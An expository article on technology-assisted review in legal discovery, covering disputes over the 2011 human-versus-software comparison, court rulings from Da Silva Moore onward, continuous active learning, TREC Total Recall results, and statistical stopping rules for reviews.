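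Their complaint about inexperienced law students is weaker. The students had recall of 76% and 80%, while professional reviewers had 25% and 37% on two of their three requests. Keeling and colleagues cite the 211 missed documents as evidence of the students' poor work, but professionals had reviewed both requests those documents came from. Experience doesn't guarantee consistency either. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues found several anomalous patterns of behaviour among trained barristers reviewing documents in a major Irish lawsuit (*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*). These patterns might have had a significant effect if nobody had controlled them.

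Poor supervision is a more convincing explanation. William Webber, who co-wrote Oard's survey, analyzed the data again in his 2011 paper *Re-examining the Effectiveness of Manual Review*. As Keeling and colleagues report, he found that the assessors varied so much that they seemed to lack the direction and quality control of a real professional review. He then excluded those who accepted an unusually high or low share of documents and reassigned their work to the more reliable assessors. This generally improved the human results on every request except one, where the assessors had already done about as well as the software-assisted team.

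The appeals raise a harder problem because they changed the scores so much. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) reports that the best submissions on four requests had an estimated recall below 20% before the appeals and about 80% afterwards. The average team contested 32% of its disagreements with the assessors, but of the two teams in the 2011 comparison, one contested more than half and the other 97.5%. Across all teams, about 90% of appeals succeeded. The assessors had no chance to reply, so the Topic Authority heard only the teams' side.

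Grossman and Cormack rightly argue that any gaps in the appeals favoured the assessors, since an error that nobody contested counted as correct. But a Topic Authority who leaned towards the teams would have had the opposite effect, and the track had no blind rulings that could show which effect was larger.

The sampling magnified the effect of some of these rulings. Webber calculated that a successful appeal over a document that every team had rejected could count up to 150 times as much as an appeal over another document, because it represented so many others in the collection. On the prepay request, the students' precision was 41% within the sample and 5% after extrapolation to the collection. The 41% is too high because the sample contained a much larger share of responsive documents than the collection did, but the 5% depends heavily on a small part of the sample.

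Keeling and colleagues add that hardly anyone reviews a whole collection by hand. Lawyers usually narrow it with search terms first, so a more useful test would compare trained software with search terms followed by manual review.

### The critics' own experiment

Keeling and colleagues also tested the effect of adding human review, using a case with more than 10 million documents. They trained a program on 9,359 labelled documents and set its cut-off at 75% recall, where its precision was 80.7%. Reviewers then read the documents above the cut-off and removed those they thought non-responsive. In a sample of 1,602 documents, they kept 1,384 and rejected 218. Subject experts agreed with 161 of the rejections and overturned the other 57. Keeling and colleagues report that the combined process had 96.4% precision, with recall 2.7 percentage points lower than the program alone.

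The precision figure appears to be a mistake. It equals 1 − 57 / 1,602, but the 57 are responsive documents that the reviewers wrongly rejected, while precision depends on the non-responsive documents they wrongly kept. If the program's precision was also 80.7% in the sample, about 309 of the documents were non-responsive. The reviewers correctly removed 161 of these, leaving about 148 among the 1,384 documents they kept. Their precision was then about 89%, so human reading raised precision by about nine percentage points rather than sixteen.

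A second analysis used 1,015 exhibits from the same case's depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before trial. The program had scored every document from 0 to 100. The median exhibit scored 95, but 425 of them (42%) scored below 90, and the lowest scored 1.3. Keeling and colleagues concluded that trained software, unlike people, can't reliably find the documents that matter most in depositions and trials.

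Their data do not support the contrast between the program and people. They had trained the program to recognise responsive documents, not important ones, and no human reviewers attempted the same task. Lawyers had picked the exhibits, so people had found all of them by definition. The scores were also more useful than the conclusion suggests, since very few documents scored above 90 but 58% of the exhibits did. The analysis does show that a lawyer who read only the highest-scoring documents would have missed many of the exhibits.

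Most people on both sides had a professional stake in the answer. Roitblat worked for OrcaTec, a discovery software company, and Oot's employer had paid for the $13.6 million review. Cormack was assessing his own team's results, and by 2011 he and Grossman were both coordinators of the Legal Track. Bruce Hedin of H5, as first author, wrote the official report on the 2009 data, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, with Tomlinson and colleagues. Among the critics, Keeling was a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, Chhatwal ran discovery at AT&T, and the other two worked for Ankura, a consultancy that advises on legal technology. The critics' interests did not all favour human review, and they said they used trained software in almost all their cases.

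### The 2017 follow-up

Cormack and Grossman tried to answer several of these objections using judgements made for purposes other than comparing people with software. They used Voorhees's three sets of assessments, which covered 49 topics in a collection of 567,528 documents. One set served as the gold standard, and the other two were each used in turn to simulate a reader. A program repeatedly selected the highest-ranked unread documents, learned from the reader's recorded judgements, and stopped some way past the point where relevant documents became scarce.

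| Process | Recall | Precision | F1 | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One assessor reads everything | 57% | 69% | 63% | 567,528 |
| The program selects documents and one assessor judges them | 55% | 81% | 62% | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second assessor settling conflicts between the program and the first | 64% | 82% | 69% | 23,662 |

With one reader, the program cut the reading by 96% and improved precision, but recall was slightly lower than in a full manual review. The main limitation was the reader, who was shown 94% of the relevant documents but recognised only 55%. Recall rose above that of the manual review only when a second assessor joined in. The manual review had no second assessor, so part of the gain may come from the extra opinion rather than from the software. However, the program reduced the work involved by picking out about 750 documents that needed a second opinion.

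The program also performed well when poorly trained. On one topic that Cormack and Grossman present in detail, the two simulated readers had recall of 34% and 59%, but the program found relevant documents at nearly the same rate whichever reader trained it. It did not multiply errors in the training judgements, although lawyers had feared it would.

A further experiment used a real exhaustive review by Roger Christman, an archivist for the state of Virginia. He had read 401,960 emails from Governor Tim Kaine's administration and sorted them in three steps. He first identified emails about the Virginia Tech shooting that the state had to preserve for legal reasons, then separated archival records from the rest, and finally decided which records to restrict. At least two years later, he judged a sample of 2,798 again without seeing his earlier decisions. After another two months, he settled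 the 901 on which his two judgments differed.

The overlap between Christman's own judgments of the same documents was 81% for the legal hold, 60% for archival records and 64% for restricted records. These figures are higher than most reported for two different people, but they show that even one expert applying the same rules does not always agree with himself. He called the final round "a challenging review", which suggests that many documents were hard to classify rather than misread.

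Cormack and Grossman then simulated a review in which Christman's original decisions trained the program, and his second set of decisions settled disagreements between the program and the originals. Averaged over the three tasks, the simulated review had 93% recall and 88% precision, compared with 95% and 83% for Christman's original reading. The difference in recall was not statistically significant. But Christman supplied both sets of decisions and the gold standard, so these scores are less independent than those from Voorhees's assessors.

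The amount of reading saved also varied widely. The simulated review covered 10% of the documents for the legal hold and 26% for restricted records, but 87% for archival records. Christman had classified about 38% of the emails in that step as archival. When records are that common, a process in which a person checks every likely record can't save much reading.

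## Da Silva Moore v. Publicis, 2012: a court accepts trained software

On 24 February 2012, Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, cited the 2011 comparison when he allowed an advertising company to use trained software in discovery. Peck (2012) believed that no court had approved such software before *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. A few months earlier, he had written in a legal magazine that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a judge to do so.

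### The case and the proposed cut-off

Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its American public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. They alleged that MSL paid women less than men and passed them over for promotion. MSL held about three million emails that might be relevant, and it wanted to use software to choose which ones its lawyers would read. The plaintiffs had few documents of their own, so their case depended heavily on that choice.

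The plaintiffs' consultant told Peck in January 2012 that they had not "taken issue with the use of predictive coding". They objected to MSL's plan to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at $5 each, or $200,000 in all. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", something bought unseen, because nobody yet knew how many responsive documents ranked below the top 40,000. He said the cutoff would depend on the results as well as the cost.

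### The protocol step by step

MSL used Axcelerate, a program made by Recommind. MSL's lawyers first read a random sample of 2,399 documents from the whole email collection. The protocol describes this sample as a baseline for calculating recall and precision, while Peck's opinion describes it as a source of training examples. Using it for both would distort the measurement, because a program usually does better on documents it has learned from than on new ones.

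The lawyers then built the rest of the seed set, mainly from keyword searches. They ran searches such as "promotion" with "Da Silva Moore" and marked the top fifty results of each as responsive or not. They marked another 4,000 documents from searches the plaintiffs had suggested. Senior lawyers did all of this, rather than the junior staff who usually review documents.

Training followed in seven rounds. In each round the program ranked the collection, the lawyers checked at least 500 of the documents it suggested, and the program learned from their corrections. MSL could stop early if a round changed the number of predicted responsive documents by less than 5% and produced no new highly relevant ones. Meeting this rule means only that the predictions have settled, which also happens when a program consistently misses one kind of document. Peck warned that he might order "another round or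 two or five or 500" if the program was still unstable after seven.

After the last round, the lawyers would read another 2,399 documents, drawn at random from those the program had rejected. The plaintiffs would have five days to object to the results, and MSL would not have to start its final review until the parties or the court had resolved any objection. In that review, MSL's lawyers would read every document that the program predicted to be responsive, so they would check everything that MSL handed over. The software would determine which documents nobody read. If the program selected more than 40,000 documents, MSL could ask the court to limit the work.

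MSL also agreed to show the plaintiffs every non-privileged document its lawyers read in the two samples, the seed set and the training rounds, along with how they had marked each one. These would include non-responsive documents, which a party normally doesn't disclose. Peck had told MSL in December that it would have to disclose them so that the plaintiffs could complain if MSL was training the program badly.

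### What a sample of 2,399 can measure

The sample size comes from a standard formula. If a share p of the collection is responsive, about 95% of random samples of n documents will give an estimate within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) of the true figure. The parties wanted a margin of two percentage points, or 0.02. When nobody knows p, the cautious choice is 0.5, which makes the margin as wide as it can be, and p(1 − p) is then 0.25. Solving for n gives:

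n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401

This assumes an unlimited collection. For three million documents the sample can be very slightly smaller:

2,401 / (1 + 2,400 / 3,000,000) = 2,399

A sample of 2,399 documents estimates prevalence to within two percentage points, and more closely when responsive documents are rare. Suppose 72 of them, or 3%, are responsive. The collection would then contain about 90,000 responsive documents, give or take 20,000. A review that stopped at 40,000 documents could not reach 60% recall, even if every document it selected was responsive. The first sample could therefore have shown that MSL's cut-off was too low.

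The sample gives no such guarantee for recall, because only the 72 responsive documents count towards that estimate. If the program finds 54 of them, its estimated recall is 75%, with a margin of about ten points either way. To cut the margin to two points, the lawyers would need a sample of about 60,000 documents, of which about 1,800 would be responsive.

Even specialists have misread samples of this kind. EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation*, a guide from an industry standards group, gives an example in which a sample of 2,488 documents, drawn from the remaining 995,000, contains 4 responsive ones. It concludes with 95% confidence that between 1,520 and 1,680 responsive documents remain, which is the central estimate of 1,600 plus or minus 5%. Four responsive documents are too few for such a precise estimate, and the correct range is roughly 440 to 4,100.

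### The plaintiffs' objections

Two days before the written opinion, the plaintiffs asked Andrew Carter, the district judge in charge of the case, to overturn Peck's rulings from a hearing on 8 February. In *Plaintiffs' Rule 72(a) Objection to the Magistrate's February 8, 2012 Discovery Rulings* (2012), they complained that the protocol contained no agreed definition of relevance and no minimum standard of accuracy. They asked whether MSL would pass or fail if 20 of the 2,399 rejected documents in the final sample were responsive. In a collection of this size, that would mean about 25,000 missed documents.

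The plaintiffs also argued that MSL had designed the process to fit its budget. At the hearing, MSL's side had said there was "no science to" the 5% stopping rule. The plaintiffs' expert said that Recommind's own patent implied reading 10% to 35% of a collection, or 300,000 to a million documents in this case. MSL answered that it was not prepared to read a million documents at this stage, so it had changed the usual procedure.

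Peck thought it was too early to set a minimum standard. He first wanted to know how many responsive documents the process would find, what it would cost, and whether the missed documents mattered. One highly relevant email among the rejected documents might be a reason to retrain the program, while several that added nothing new might not be. This is a sensible way to decide when to stop, but it gave the plaintiffs no figure to hold MSL to. In *Technology-Assisted Review*, a lawyers' survey of the early rulings, Burns and Morton (2014) considered doubt about reliability the plaintiffs' most reasonable objection.

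The plaintiffs also wanted Peck to test MSL's method under Rule 702 and the Supreme Court's Daubert decision, which require federal judges to keep unreliable expert testimony away from juries. They complained that the experts who spoke at the hearing had not done so under oath. Peck replied that Rule 702 governs what a jury may hear at trial. Whether an email is admissible depends on the email itself, for example on whether it is hearsay, not on how a lawyer found it.

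That refutes the claim that Rule 702 applied directly. But the plaintiffs had also cited earlier opinions in which judges said they needed expert evidence to decide whether a search method was adequate. Peck had quoted one of these opinions himself in 2009. In Da Silva Moore, he had no sworn evidence about MSL's protocol, and the studies he relied on had not tested it.

### Peck's reasons and Carter's review

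Peck gave five reasons for allowing the software:

1. The parties had agreed to use it.
2. There were more than three million documents to review.
3. It was better than the alternatives, which were keyword searches and reading everything.
4. The rules required the cost of discovery to be proportionate to the case.
5. MSL had proposed a transparent process.

The plaintiffs denied that they had agreed. They had signed the protocol because Peck told both sides to submit a joint version reflecting his rulings, and they had added a paragraph objecting to the entire protocol.

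The research gave only limited support to Peck's claim that the software was better. He wrote that statistics "clearly show" computerised searches to be at least as accurate as manual review, citing the 2011 comparison and the study of the Verizon documents. Roitblat and colleagues had found their two systems at least as accurate as the human teams on every measure, but only when they scored the systems and teams against the original review, which was itself unreliable. Keeling and colleagues later complained that enthusiasts had exaggerated both studies. However, the ruling did not depend on this claim, because manual review of three million emails was never realistic. The practical alternative was keyword search, and Peck had better evidence against that. He cited the 20% recall in the STAIRS test, and in MSL's own collection the word "training" alone produced 165,208 hits.

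In April, Carter (2012) upheld the rulings in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe SA*. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and he found that these rulings were neither. He thought it did not matter whether the plaintiffs had agreed, because they could take part in the training and raise objections before and after MSL handed over its documents. He called their doubts about reliability premature and said he would not let them lose relevant information if the method failed. A law firm's memo, *Judge Carter Adopts Magistrate Judge Peck's Order* (2012), noted that he had ruled on procedural grounds and had not endorsed predictive coding as a general solution.

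The plaintiffs had meanwhile accused Peck of bias. According to Gibbons Law Alert's *Predictive Coding Upheld by District Court*, they asked him to leave the case largely because he had spoken in favour of the software at industry conferences. He refused, and their formal motion was still pending when Carter ruled.

### What the opinion did not decide

Many early reports wrongly said that Peck had ordered the use of predictive coding. MSL had chosen it, and Peck had ruled on how MSL should use it. In a footnote, he corrected "the many blogs about this case", which he said had followed a press release from the plaintiffs' vendor. In April, after that correction, the blog post *Judge Carter Upholds Judge Peck in Da Silva Moore Case* (2012) still said that he had "compelled" the parties to use the technology.

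Some lawyers also read the opinion too broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *Federal Judge Approves Predictive Coding Technology for eDiscovery* said that the opinion would help parties win approval for the software "even over objections". Peck considered a case with objections slightly harder and did not have to decide it, although he indicated that he would ask the objecting party what method it preferred. He did not endorse any vendor or program, and he warned that the same protocol might not suit other cases. He ruled before MSL had finished training the software, so his opinion contains no evidence of how well it worked.

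### Who sees the training documents, and who chooses the method

Three years later, in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale S.A.*, a lawsuit between two mining companies, Peck (2015) described it as "black letter law" that courts would let a producing party use trained software if it wished. But judges still disagreed about whether that party had to disclose its training documents. One had ordered full access to the seed set, apart from privileged documents. Another found no authority for such an order, though he advised the producing party in his case to reconsider its refusal to disclose.

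Some lawyers argued that the law protecting a lawyer's preparatory work should cover the seed set. Disclosure also gives the requesting party non-responsive documents to which it has no right. But training errors occur. In a case between Bridgestone and IBM, the parties told the judge that some seed documents listed as non-responsive were responsive.

Peck did not have to settle the matter, because Rio Tinto and Vale had agreed to disclose their training documents. But he now put less weight on disclosure than he had in 2012. He suggested that a requesting party could instead look for gaps in what it received, ask for an estimate of recall at the end, and have the other side check samples of the rejected documents. He added that the seed set matters much less in continuous active learning, where training goes on throughout the review. Checks at the end are useful because they test the result,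 and a well-chosen seed set does not guarantee high recall, but a precise estimate needs a large sample. Peck also warned that if the software were held to a higher standard than keywords or manual review, a party might spend more on arguing about it than it saved by using it.

The next dispute was whether a court could force an unwilling party to use the software. Pauline Hyles, who was suing New York City for employment discrimination, wanted the City to use it, but the City preferred keywords. Courts had refused similar requests, but in those cases the producing party had already spent more than $1 million on its search. The City had spent little, if anything. Peck (2016), in *Hyles v. City of New York*, agreed with Hyles that trained software was generally cheaper and better, but still refused to impose it. He followed a Sedona Conference principle that the party producing the documents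 is best placed to choose its method. The City's search had to be reasonable, but it did not have to use the best tool. If Hyles later found the results deficient, the City might have to search again. Peck accepted that refusing to use the software might one day be unreasonable, but wrote that it was not yet.

The City refused to give up keywords partly because it doubted the two sides could work together on a seed set. Shared training had helped persuade Peck to approve the software in 2012.

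In England, Matthews (2016) approved trained software in *Pyrrho Investments Ltd v MWB Property Ltd*, a claim for tens of millions of pounds against company directors. Removing duplicates had reduced 17.6 million files to 3.1 million. English rules required a reasonable search and allowed automated methods, but did not specify how far a program could replace human readers. eDiscovery Daily's *Predictive Coding is Officially Approved in First English Case* (2016) reports that Matthews cited Da Silva Moore and the "enormous" cost of a manual search. In the process he described, the parties first agree on a protocol, including the sample size, the reviewers and the margin of error.

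As Tabatabai pointed out in *Pyrrho*, Matthews was approving a method both sides had agreed on. The case therefore did not test whether a party could use the software against its opponent's wishes, let alone whether a court could force a party to use it. An Irish court had already allowed the software over the defendants' opposition in 2015. Later in 2016, the law firm BCLP announced the first such success in England in *BLP wins first contested application to use predictive coding technology in disclosure* (2016).

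## Continuous active learning and the problem of when to stop

### Three ways to choose the training documents

In Da Silva Moore, MSL planned to train its program in seven rounds, stop, and then review whatever the program had selected. The Waterloo team in the 2011 comparison had not separated training from review. It kept reading the highest-ranked documents and retraining its program on what it read. In 2014, Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, complained that vendors often relied on the 2011 comparison to support products that did not work like this. They divided the available methods according to how each one chooses the documents that train the classifier:

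- Random training, which they call simple passive learning. Lawyers usually label a random sample, the program learns from it, and the lawyers then review the documents that the program selects.
- Uncertainty sampling, or simple active learning. In each round the program picks the documents it finds hardest to classify, and the lawyers label them. When more training no longer seems worth the cost, the lawyers review what the program selects.
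- Continuous active learning. The program always picks the unread documents with the highest scores, so training and review are the same activity.

Suppose a classifier gives three unread documents scores of 3.1, 0.1 and −2.5, where a positive score means "probably responsive". Random training is equally likely to pick any of them. Uncertainty sampling picks the document scoring 0.1, because its label will improve the classifier most. Continuous active learning picks the one scoring 3.1, which improves the classifier less but which the lawyers probably need to read anyway.

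Supporters of training on random samples argued that a hand-picked training set might not represent all the responsive documents and would bias the program. Cormack and Grossman replied that a random sample is also biased, towards common kinds of document. In their example, a collection has 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, and 1% of each are responsive. A random sample of 1,100 documents will include about ten responsive emails but only about one responsive spreadsheet, with a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of no responsive spreadsheets at all. The program might then learn that spreadsheets are never responsive and miss all 1,000 responsive ones.

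Continuous active learning works as follows:

1. Run a keyword search and have a lawyer label some of the results.
2. Train a classifier on every document labelled so far.
3. Use it to score all the unread documents.
4. Have the lawyer read and label the batch with the highest scores.
5. Add the new labels to the training set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the lawyer has found enough responsive documents.

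The program uses each classifier only to choose the next batch, not to select the documents to hand over, and then replaces it with a newly trained one. There is therefore no need to decide when training is complete, but someone still has to decide what counts as "enough" in step 6.

### The 2014 experiment

Cormack and Grossman compared the three methods on eight review tasks. Four were the Enron requests that Waterloo had handled in the 2009 Legal Track, and the other four were three regulators' requests and a subpoena from real legal matters. Hiring people to repeat every review would have cost too much, so whenever a method needed a label for a document, software looked up the decision a human reviewer had made about it in an earlier review. They measured final recall against a separate gold standard.

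All three methods used the same learning algorithm and batches of 1,000 documents. Continuous active learning and uncertainty sampling began with 1,000 results from a keyword search, and random training began with 1,000 random documents. For each method, Cormack and Grossman plotted recall against the number of documents read, including those read for training. The curve for continuous active learning rose steeply after the first batch, began to level off at about 70% recall, and was nearly flat above 80%. The curve for random training stayed low until training ended, then rose and flattened at a lower recall.

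The table gives the number of documents that the simulated reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall.

| Task | Responsive documents / collection | Continuous active learning | Uncertainty sampling, best case | Random training, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | 2,454 / 723,537 | 6,000 | 7,000 | 56,000 |
| Deals under FAS 140 | 9,514 / 723,537 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 26,000 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 / 723,537 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 99,000 |
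| Football and gambling | 8,850 / 723,537 | 11,000 | 13,000 | 35,000 |
| Regulator's request A | 4,001 / 1,118,116 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Regulator's request B | 6,236 / 409,277 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Subpoena C | 1,170 / 293,549 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |
| Regulator's request D | 15,926 / 405,796 | 18,000 | 18,000 | 37,000 |

Random training did worst on every task, though the difference on the subpoena was small. Uncertainty sampling's results were almost as good as those of continuous active learning, but they assume that the lawyers stopped training at the ideal moment, which Cormack and Grossman could identify only with hindsight. On the prepay request, stopping after 5,000 training documents meant reading 7,000 in all, while stopping after 2,000 meant reading 237,000. Continuous active learning's main practical advantage over uncertainty sampling was therefore that nobody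 had to guess when to stop training.

The starting documents could still matter a great deal. When continuous active learning began with 1,000 random documents instead of search results, it did about as well on most tasks, but on the financial forecasts request it needed 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. The random batch had contained only two responsive documents, too few for the program to learn from. Starting with a crude search for "forecast", "earnings", "profit", "quarter" or "balance sheet" was enough to prevent this, even though only 3.4% of the results were responsive.

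The experiment's labels have a weakness. For the Enron requests, the simulated reviewer's decisions came from Waterloo's own submissions, and Waterloo had found those documents with an early form of continuous active learning. If that method tended to miss some kind of responsive document, the simulated reviewer would have rejected such documents whichever method was being tested. For the real matters, the gold standard was the set of documents the party had eventually handed over, so anything its original search had missed counted as non-responsive. These problems could have narrowed or widened the gaps between methods, but they are unlikely to explain a difference of 6,000 documents against 56,000.

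### AutoTAR

The 2014 version still needed a keyword query and a fixed batch size. An opponent might distrust such choices, and a poor one could spoil the review. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, removed most of them in a version called AutoTAR:

1. Start with one responsive document. If nobody has one, use the text of the request as an artificial document.
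2. Choose 100 unread documents at random and temporarily label them non-responsive, without reading them.
3. Train the classifier, then remove the 100 temporary examples.
4. Have the reviewer read and label the highest-scoring batch, which at first is a single document.
5. Increase the batch size by 10%, rounded up.
6. Repeat from step 2 with a new random 100.

The single starting document guarantees that the classifier has at least one responsive example, but it also needs non-responsive examples to learn to distinguish the two. When 1% of a collection is responsive, about one of the 100 temporary non-responsive labels will be wrong. The program discards all of these labels after each round, so a mistake is unlikely to persist.

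The batches grow from 1 document to 2, 3 and so on up to 11, then to 13, 15 and 17. Small batches at the start let the program retrain after almost every decision, while it has few examples to learn from. Later batches have to be larger because retraining after every document throughout the review would mean scoring the whole collection hundreds of thousands of times.

On the prepay request, AutoTAR reached 75% recall after 2,200 to 2,400 documents, depending on the starting document. The older version needed 3,400 with the same word weights. Starting from a random responsive document, the top search result or the artificial document made no consistent difference, either on this request or on 103 Reuters news topics. On a few other topics, AutoTAR failed, finding almost nothing beyond its starting document. Cormack and Grossman argued that a reviewer would notice such a failure at once and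 start again, but there is no such warning when a search finds one kind of responsive document and misses another.

### The Total Recall Track

TREC's Total Recall Track tested other methods against this one in 2015 and 2016. Cormack and Grossman, who helped run the track, gave every entrant a free version of AutoTAR as the baseline, with a slightly different learning algorithm from the original. Entrants submitted documents one at a time to a server, which immediately returned the official judgement of each. Reporting when they would have stopped was optional in 2015 and required in 2016.

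NIST's *Proceedings* for 2015 include entrants' own summaries. Mihai Lupu of the Vienna University of Technology changed the baseline's word weighting and combined several classifiers, but found the baseline "extremely strong" and could not consistently beat it. Three lawyers calling themselves the e-Discovery Team reported better results after combining their own searches with software from the vendor Kroll Ontrack. They said they had found relevant documents faster than the automatic methods on all 30 topics and had the highest F1 at the point where they chose to stop.

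The same lawyers entered again in 2016, as did Catalyst, another vendor. In the main test that year, entrants searched 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida for documents on 34 topics, such as the 2000 election recount. In *TREC 2016 Total Recall Track Overview*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017) measured recall at the point where an entrant had submitted as many documents as there were relevant ones, so a perfect search would score 100%.

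| Entry | Recall at that point | Recall when the entrant would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, given only a topic title | 68% | 95% |
| Baseline, given a title and description | 71% | 95% |
| SFSU, a university team, better of two entries | 71% | 97% |
| e-Discovery Team | 67% | 74% |
| Catalyst | 51% | 74% |

The e-Discovery Team was nearly as fast as the baseline at first but stopped much earlier. Stopping early can produce a high F1, because the last documents reviewed are mostly irrelevant, but it left a quarter of the relevant documents unfound. SFSU did slightly better than the baseline on the Bush emails, but not on the other two collections, and its program took more than ten times as long to run. Grossman and colleagues concluded that no entry in either year had consistently achieved higher recall with less reading than the baseline.

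They also tested two common suspicions about automatic review: that it finds routine documents but misses important ones, and that it misses unusual kinds of document. At its stopping point, the baseline's recall was 97% for documents the assessors had marked as important. The assessors had also sorted the relevant emails into 348 subtopics, and average recall across these was 95%, about the same as for whole topics.

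The choice of documents to judge is harder to defend. The organisers had used interactive searches and machine learning to find documents for the assessors, which may have favoured entries that searched in a similar way. As a check, three other assessors judged a sample of 50 documents per topic. The e-Discovery Team's recall, by their majority vote, was 66% at the first point in the table, compared with 59% for the baseline without a description and 62% with one. The baseline overtook the team as reading continued, and had recall of 88% at its stopping point compared with the team's 74%. The team's early lead gives some support to the lawyers' claim to be faster, but the samples were small and the counts may leave out documents that human teams read without submitting.

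Grossman and colleagues answered the charge of bias by pointing to similar results on three independently labelled collections, including the Virginia emails that Roger Christman had classified and a set of 800,000 tweets. But only fully automatic programs could enter the tests on these collections, so the results cannot show whether the official judgements put the human-assisted teams at a disadvantage.

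### Ten documents as a test of completeness

A review by continuous active learning could go on until the lawyers had read everything. One common way to decide when to stop is to set aside a random sample, have lawyers label it, and check from time to time what share of the sample's responsive documents the program has found. But if the lawyers check this estimate often and stop the first time it passes 75%, they are likely to stop when chance has pushed it too high.

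The target rule avoids this. Cormack and Grossman described it in 2016 in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*. A reviewer first reads documents at random until they have found ten responsive ones. The usual loop then runs without any information about these ten, and the review stops once the loop has found them all.

To see why this works, imagine all the responsive documents listed in the order in which the loop would find them. The ten targets are a random selection from this list, so each has a 70% chance of being in its first 70%. The review can stop before reaching 70% recall only if all ten are there, and the probability of that is:

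0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or about 3%

Cormack and Grossman promise only that the risk is below 5%, because their proof uses a looser approximation. The exact calculation also gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Recall will usually be much higher. The last of ten random targets lies, on average, 10/11 (91%) of the way through the list, and an entry that used the rule on the Bush emails in 2016 averaged 93% recall when it stopped.

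The guarantee holds for any ranking method, provided the ranking doesn't depend on the targets. But it covers only documents the reviewer would recognise as responsive. If the reviewer wrongly rejects every document of a certain kind, none of them can be among the ten targets.

The rule requires much more reading when responsive documents are rare. Finding ten of them at random takes about 10 / prevalence documents: 1,000 at a prevalence of 1%, 10,000 at 0.1% and 100,000 at 0.01%. On the financial forecasts request, where prevalence was 0.25%, the reviewer would have to read about 4,000 random documents, roughly as many as AutoTAR needed to reach 75% recall. In a collection with fewer than ten responsive documents, the reviewer would have to read everything.

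### The knee rule and larger samples

The knee rule requires no extra reading. It plots the number of responsive documents found against the number read, which usually gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. The program draws a straight line from the start of the curve to its latest point, and the knee is where the curve is furthest above that line. The program then divides the slope before the knee by the slope after it, and the review stops when this ratio passes a set threshold. If the first 3,000 documents included 1,500 responsive ones and the next 1,000 included 20, the slopes are 0.5 and 0.02, and the ratio is 25.

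Cormack and Grossman tested their rules on 555 topics and found that the knee rule was about as reliable as the target rule and took substantially less reading. However, the evidence for its reliability is only empirical. A curve can flatten because few responsive documents remain, or because the loop has exhausted one kind of responsive document before reaching another.

The 2016 track allows a comparison on three collections. The baseline used a cruder rule, stopping once the number of non-responsive documents read exceeded 1,000 plus half the number of responsive ones.

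| Collection | Target rule | Knee rule | Baseline's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush emails, 34 topics | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Emails of two Illinois governors, 6 topics | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Tweets, 4 topics | 93% | 80% | 93% |

These figures are the average recall at the point where each entry would have stopped. The knee rule did best on the Illinois emails but stopped far too early on the tweets, which suggests that a threshold chosen on some collections may not suit a new one. Four topics are too few to tell how often that happens.

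Lewis, Yang and Frieder later showed that the target rule is one case of a more general method, in which the reviewer draws a larger sample and stops before the loop has found every responsive document in it. Suppose the sample has 30 responsive documents and the review stops when the loop has found 26 of them. If recall were only 70%, the chance of having found at least 26 would be 3%, about the same risk as with ten out of ten. At a prevalence of 1%, the larger sample requires reviewing about 3,000 documents instead of 1,000. But the loop will stop at about 84% recall on average (26/31) rather than 91%, and the last few per cent are usually the most expensive to find. They concluded that the smallest possible sample almost never gives the lowest total cost. Of the earlier certification rules they examined, they found only the target rule statistically valid.

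A party that wants the highest possible recall gains little from stopping at 84%, even if it can prove with little effort that it has passed 70%. Cormack and Grossman objected to judging a review by a single threshold, under which 69% recall is a failure and 70% is a success. They suggested measuring a loss that grows disproportionately with the shortfall. If the loss is the square of the share of relevant documents missed, a method that always achieves 71% recall has a loss of 0.29² = 0.084, although it passes a 70% threshold every time. A method that achieves 95% in nine reviews out of ten but falls below the threshold, at 65%, in the other has an average loss of only about 0.015.

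*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a formula from ecology that estimates how many species a survey has missed. No formula can settle the legal question of whether further review is worth its cost.

### Perfect reviewers, interested authors and rival vendors

The server in the Total Recall Track gave programs the same relevance judgments that were used for scoring, so by that standard it never made a mistake. A recall of 95% therefore means that the program presented 95% of the relevant documents for review, though a real reviewer might have missed some of them. In Cormack and Grossman's 2017 simulation, fallible reviewers recognised far fewer relevant documents than they were shown.

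The objection applies less to the 2014 experiment, where the simulated reviewer did make mistakes. On regulator's request A, only 31% of the documents it accepted were responsive by the gold standard, and continuous active learning still did best. But the simulated reviewer always gave the same document the same label, while a person may tire or change their mind. Cormack and Grossman acknowledged this and guessed that using human reviewers would favour their method, because people would see responsive documents early and similar ones together. They left this for others to test. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) used human reviewers in an Irish lawsuit, which removes the problem of simulation, but one of the two programs it compared was Grossman and Cormack's own.

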